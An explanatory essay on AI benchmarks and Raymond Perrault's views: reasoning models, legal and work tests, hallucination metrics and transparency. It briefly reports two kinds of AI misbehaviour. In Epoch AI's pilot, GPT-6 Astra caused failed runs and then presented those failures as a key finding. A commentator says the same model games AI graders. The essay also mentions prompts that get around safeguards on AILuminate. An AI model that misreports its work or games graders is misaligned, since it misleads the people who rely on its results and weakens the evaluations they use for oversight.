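Developers turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model by adding reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training makes successful behavior more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simple version for its R1 model in January 2025. Suppose the model attempts a math problem eight times and gets the right answer twice. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. The two right attempts score above average, so the training adjusts the model to produce more like them and fewer like the other six. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning if a rule can check the answer.

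Models trained this way write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more computation on each question. Stanford HAI reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4 percent on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent. But o1 was nearly six times as expensive and 30 times slower.

This weakens the part of Perrault's argument about data. The supply of human writing may well be close to its limit, but a model can practice on any problem whose answer a computer can check. His point about cost was reasonable but limited. The $191 million for Gemini Ultra was the AI Index's own estimate, and it covered only computing, according to the investment firm Radical Ventures. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 was $78 million. These figures show that larger training runs were becoming very expensive, but not that they would stop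 working.

Whether reasoning models refute Perrault's conclusion depends on what he meant by "the same fundamental algorithms". He may have meant the standard method of the time, which was to train a bigger model to predict more text. This is the more natural reading, since he had just been talking about the limits of data and money. If so, reasoning models confirm his conclusion, because a new training method did what scale had not. GPT-4.1, which was not a reasoning model, solved 20 of the 360 planning tasks, and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump probably came from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

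He could also have meant something more basic, such as neural networks that learn by adjusting their parameters a little at a time. Reasoning models still learn that way, and reinforcement learning is decades old. If Perrault thought that planning would require a different kind of system, perhaps with a conventional planner inside it, the results are evidence against his view. It isn't clear from the interview which he meant.

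Epoch AI's capabilities index offers broader evidence. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Companies probably put less effort into the older kind of model after 2024, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap. The comparison does suggest that the change of method mattered a great deal and that the old approach was still producing gains.

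Perrault's condition has therefore held up better than the pessimism around it. The interview is undated, but it came after mid-April 2024 and does not mention reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released that September.

### Mathematics and clocks

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against the claim that language models lack symbolic reasoning. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The previous year's AI result was 28 points, enough for a silver medal.

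AI systems soon began solving research-level problems too. In the 2025 AI Index, the best systems could solve only 2 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the benchmark's top level. Tier 4 has 50 problems that take most mathematicians several weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI also says the model has helped solve long-open mathematics problems. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The claim that these systems lack symbolic reasoning may have been true in 2024, but it is no longer plausible.

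Perrault's examples in 2026 were instead about uneven abilities, including reading analog clocks. ClockBench tests this with 720 questions about 180 clock designs. When it appeared in 2025, the best model scored 13.3 percent and people scored 89.1 percent, The Decoder reported. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6 percent, according to Stanford HAI. GPT-5.4 is about half a year older than GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may well do better. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, compared with about one to three hours for the models.

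Perrault said the models lean on language and can ignore images. That is probably only part of the explanation, since a model that ignored the pictures completely would almost never get the exact time. Stanford HAI describes a study by Fu and colleagues in which models used the image but combined its details badly. After training on 5,000 artificial clock images, the models improved on familiar designs but still failed on photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour hand with the minute hand, it also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed.

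A clock error of this kind can start with misreading the picture, before any reasoning about time, so it doesn't renew support for the 2024 claim about planning and symbols. But it supports Perrault's older warning against judging a system's general ability by its best results, because few people who can do Olympiad mathematics have trouble telling the time.

Perrault, who has worked in AI since the 1970s, told SRI in 2026 that he was "both surprised and not surprised" by where the field had arrived. He said researchers had long recognized that AI might change the world, but the pace of the past several years "isn't something we could have anticipated".

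## What benchmark scores say about usefulness and trustworthiness

In April 2026 Perrault told IEEE Spectrum that the field lacks measures of how well a system has to work in a particular setting. For example, he said, someone who knows that a system scored 75 percent on a legal benchmark still knows little about how well it would fit into a law practice.

This complaint is partly about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A law firm that buys a system because of its score infers that the system is good at legal reasoning, and from this that it will be useful to the firm's lawyers. The first inference fails if the system saw the questions in training, or if they cover only a small part of legal reasoning. The second can fail even if the skill is real, because a system may reason well about a contract it is given but miss the contract that matters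 among a client's files. Strictly speaking, construct validity concerns the first inference, while Perrault's example is mostly about the second.

Even if both inferences hold, the firm still has to decide how well the system must perform. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index comes close to describing what Perrault wants. Its example under "validity and reliability" is a team that sets its target accuracy and failure thresholds before launch, tests the system against them and keeps monitoring it in use. Those thresholds depend on the job. A firm might tolerate a fair number of errors from a system that sorts documents for lawyers to read, but almost none from one that drafts court filings.

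### LegalBench and a ten-step task

LegalBench is a set of short legal reasoning exercises, such as deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay. A score of 75 percent is no longer competitive on Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard. On October 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56 percent, and the top 27 models were within four points of one another. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 was only about four points behind the leader.

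A firm would probably do better to choose among these models on grounds other than their benchmark scores. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.3 points less than Fable 5 at less than a sixth of the price. Stanford HAI reports in its 2026 Index that, with the leading models so close in capability, companies across the industry increasingly compete on cost, reliability and usefulness.

A score of 88.56 percent sounds high, but small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps, the system has an 88.56 percent chance of getting each one right, the steps are independent and nobody corrects any mistakes. The chance that all ten are right is

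0.8856¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 75 percent of the time would complete a ten-step task about 6 percent of the time. To complete the task nine times out of ten, it would need to get each step right about 99 percent of the time.

Real legal work differs from this model. Errors tend to cluster because some cases are harder than others. In the extreme case, a system gets every step right in 88.56 percent of cases and every step wrong in the rest, so its success rate on whole tasks is also 88.56 percent. People also check one another's work. If a reviewer catches and fixes half of the errors at each step, the chance of a correct result rises from 30 to about 55 percent. Some mistakes don't affect the outcome, while a single invented court decision can ruin a filing. And a LegalBench question isn't really a step in a lawyer's task, so there is no good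 reason to expect the same error rate. The calculation shows only that a firm can't infer its own success rate from the benchmark.

Tests that resemble professional work more closely give mixed results. Sherman's *Frontier AI Models Struggle With Complex Legal Tasks, Benchmarking Study Finds* describes a study in which experienced legal professionals graded 16 models on four types of legal work. Many models did well on simple tasks such as document review, but most struggled with more specialized ones. Percipient, the company behind the study, sells document review services, so it has a commercial interest in how people see these tools.

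Benchmark scores also depend heavily on the passing mark. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark for tax work has 50 assignments spread over 1,789 files, and the system has to spot issues that the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it meets 95 percent of the grading criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 percent of the time. A model that met 90 percent of the criteria on every assignment would score zero, even though an accountant might find its drafts very useful. Surge AI sells data for training AI models, and it too benefits from tests that expose gaps.

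### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested language models on its own staff's jobs. *How close is AI to taking my job?* explains the idea, which is to pick tasks that people do regularly, see how well AI does them, and repeat the exercise as models improve. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, was the first to try it, and the AI failed every task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on a larger version with five kinds of task, including graphic design and research planning. Staff graded each piece of work by the standards they would apply to a colleague's. A score of 100 percent meant that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent.

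This does not mean that the models could do 65 percent of the job, because they may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the output of the models it was testing that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A human researcher who did this would have wasted more of a colleague's time than the correct parts of the report saved.

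*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, but the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is direct evidence for Perrault's view, since an employer who relied on the index would have expected them to do about equally well.

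The study is small, however, and all the work comes from a single research organization. With about five kinds of task, a 17-point gap in the average could come from two on which one model did about 40 points worse. No model passed any task, but that is partly because Epoch AI left out work that models could already do. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

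Another test of professional work ranked the two models in the opposite order, so "real work" is evidently too broad a category for one reliable ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 14 data suppliers, in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that its gains over Fable 5.2 were concentrated in science-heavy fields. He says it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants. If he is right, it should do better on tasks with precise instructions than on the open-ended work that Epoch AI gave it.

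### Evidence that scores track broad ability

Benchmark scores can still be useful to an employer. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives overall Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two were also the best models in the October test on Epoch AI's own work. Lee also gives separate scores for each field. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with a record 170, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A software company would learn more from the software engineering scores than from the overall ranking.

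The index can also serve as a baseline. For its benchmark based on the game Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI plots each model's actual score against the score the index predicts. A model that scores well above its prediction is better at the game than expected from its general ability. An employer could make the same comparison with its own tasks to find out whether the index predicts performance on them well.

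Over longer periods, results on paid work have risen along with benchmark scores. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with one from a paid professional, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5 percent at the benchmark's release to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the latter figure as 16.1 percent and dates the rise to between October 2025 and July 2026. The newer models also had better supporting software, so not all of the improvement came from the models themselves.

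Scores are therefore a reasonable guide to large differences, such as those between one generation of models and the next. They are much less useful for choosing between close rivals. They also don't show how well a system must work, which was Perrault's question. Fable 5 had the top score on both LegalBench (88.56 percent) and the Remote Labor Index (about 16 percent). Nobody could have calculated the second score from the first, because the two tests cover different kinds of work.

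### Measuring more than accuracy

Perrault raised the question of trust in his 2024 interview with SRI. He had asked ChatGPT to summarize his career, and "it got two or three things very clearly wrong". He noticed the mistakes because he knew the facts, but a stranger could not have told from the summary which statements were false. This makes hallucination a different problem from ordinary low accuracy.

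On responsible AI, Perrault said in the interview that being able to measure fairness, privacy and security is "essential to policymakers" when they decide how to regulate new systems. He expected researchers to get better at measuring them. A regulator who wants to require that a hiring system be fair needs a way to check whether it is, which an accuracy score can't provide.

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2022, is one attempt to measure several properties at once. It uses a grid with a row for each use, such as answering questions or summarizing news, and a column for each property. The original version had seven columns: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The researchers ran 30 models under the same conditions and filled in as much of the grid as they could.

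Some columns reuse the same questions. To measure robustness, the researchers add typing errors and other small changes and score the model again, much as Christopher Potts did with his misspelled "Christmas". To measure fairness, they make changes such as rewriting questions in African American English. Calibration compares a model's confidence with its results. If a model assigns a probability of 80 percent to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. Suppose two models are both 80 percent accurate, but one is equally confident about everything while the other is unsure mainly when it is wrong. A lawyer with limited time would much prefer the second, because its confidence shows which answers to check.

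HELM shows such differences, but how much each property should count depends on the use, which is again Perrault's point about settings. The results also depend on the language. On a later Arabic version of HELM, Stanford HAI reports, a model developed in the region outscored GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a Slovenian test of common sense, several leading models lost nearly half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect.

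### What a hallucination rate measures

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, measures a model's knowledge separately from how it responds when it lacks that knowledge. It has 6,000 questions in six areas, including law and health. Models gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones and lose nothing for declining to answer.

Say that a model answers c of n questions correctly, gets w wrong and declines the rest. Leaving partly correct answers aside, the three main measures are:

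- accuracy = c / n
- hallucination rate = w / (n − c)
- index = 100 × (c − w) / n

Suppose model A gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 450 wrong, and declines 50. Model B gets 300 right and 140 wrong, and declines 560. A's accuracy is 50 percent and B's is 30 percent, but A's hallucination rate is 450/500, or 90 percent, while B's is 140/700, or 20 percent. On the index, B scores 16 and A scores 5. An ordinary accuracy test would rank A first and give it credit for guessing.

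In Artificial Analysis's results for 26 models, which the 2026 Index reproduces, hallucination rates ran from 22 percent for a version of Grok 4.20 to 94 percent for a small open OpenAI model. The rate was 89 percent for GPT-5.4, 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to give the right one, so GPT-5.4's 89 percent is not the share of all its answers that were false. The Index states that a lower rate implies a model that is more knowledgeable or better recognizes its own uncertainty. The second explanation fits the formula better, since a model that knows very little can still have a low rate by declining to answer.

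A test by the company Vectara produces much lower figures. It checks how often models add false information when they summarize news articles, and the top 15 models in the Index did so between 1.8 and 5.4 percent of the time. In this test the model is given the article, and the rate covers all its summaries rather than only its failures. Neither benchmark measures "hallucination" in general. Vectara's kind of test is more relevant to a firm that wants summaries of witness statements, and AA-Omniscience is more relevant to one that wants answers from the model's memory.

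The Index mixes up two tests in its chapter highlights. Right after the range of 22 to 94 percent, it reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 percent, as if both results came from the same benchmark. The second comes from KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. If a user says they believe that people use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes. Models often fail to acknowledge the belief because it is false. Newer models in the study correctly answered 95 percent of questions about other people's false beliefs, compared with 62.6 percent of those about the user's own. This is a weakness, particularly in a system that talks to patients, but it is not hallucination in the usual sense.

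These figures predate the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Ethan Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest model still falls well short of people in some areas, but that the gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That is one experienced user's impression. If it holds more widely, Perrault's example of a career summary with obvious mistakes may already be dated, though the remaining errors could be harder for users to notice.

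### Missing data and conflicting goals

Two years after Perrault called for measures of responsible AI, the Index team still found few results to report. The 2026 edition has two tables of the benchmark results that developers published for seven leading models, with nine benchmarks in each. The table for general capabilities has 36 of its 63 possible entries filled, while the table for safety and responsible AI has only 5, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5.

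Stanford HAI cautions that the companies are not necessarily ignoring these risks, because they also run internal tests. But outsiders can't compare models using tests that only one company has seen. Some of the gap also exists because these risks are hard to measure. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for medical diagnosis, so a single fairness score for a general-purpose model would have the same weakness as Perrault's legal score.

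Counts of actual harm also have problems. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its editors rely heavily on English-language media and prominent cases. The number of people using AI also grew, so the count can't show whether a typical use became more dangerous.

Safety scores are easier to compare, but they depend on how hard the testers try to break the system. On the AILuminate benchmark, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use. When testers used prompts designed to get around the safeguards, every model did worse. A bank facing determined fraudsters would therefore need to look at different results than a school would.

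A benchmark score may cover only part of what people care about, even if its name is reassuring. GDPx includes a category for alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 percent there, four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz still considers the model "pretty misaligned" because it tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward. The score and his assessment could both be correct, since a model can handle personal data well and still game a test.

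Improving one property can also make another worse. The Index team cites studies in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy. The first conflict can arise when developers add random noise during training to prevent anyone from recovering an individual's record from the model. The noise may obscure patterns that appear in a few hundred records but not those that appear in a million, making the model less accurate for small groups. The Index team found no agreed way to settle such conflicts. With measurements, the policymakers Perrault had in mind could see how much a given gain in privacy reduces fairness, but they would still have to decide whether to accept the reduction.

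### Declining transparency

Checking any of these properties is harder when companies publish less about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added criteria and companies, which partly explains the fall. Still, companies disclosed least about basic matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. In their 2026 introduction, published by Stanford HAI, Perrault and Gil described the wider problem as a field that is "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt".

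The lack of disclosure affects the Index's own numbers. The 2026 edition estimates the carbon emissions from training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Perrault cautioned in IEEE Spectrum that the estimate relies on inputs that cannot be verified. Such estimates typically multiply the computers' power draw by the length of the training run and by the emissions per unit of electricity, so errors in the inputs compound. If each input is really 30 percent higher than assumed, the true total is 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the estimate. xAI could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how much electricity the training used and where it came from.
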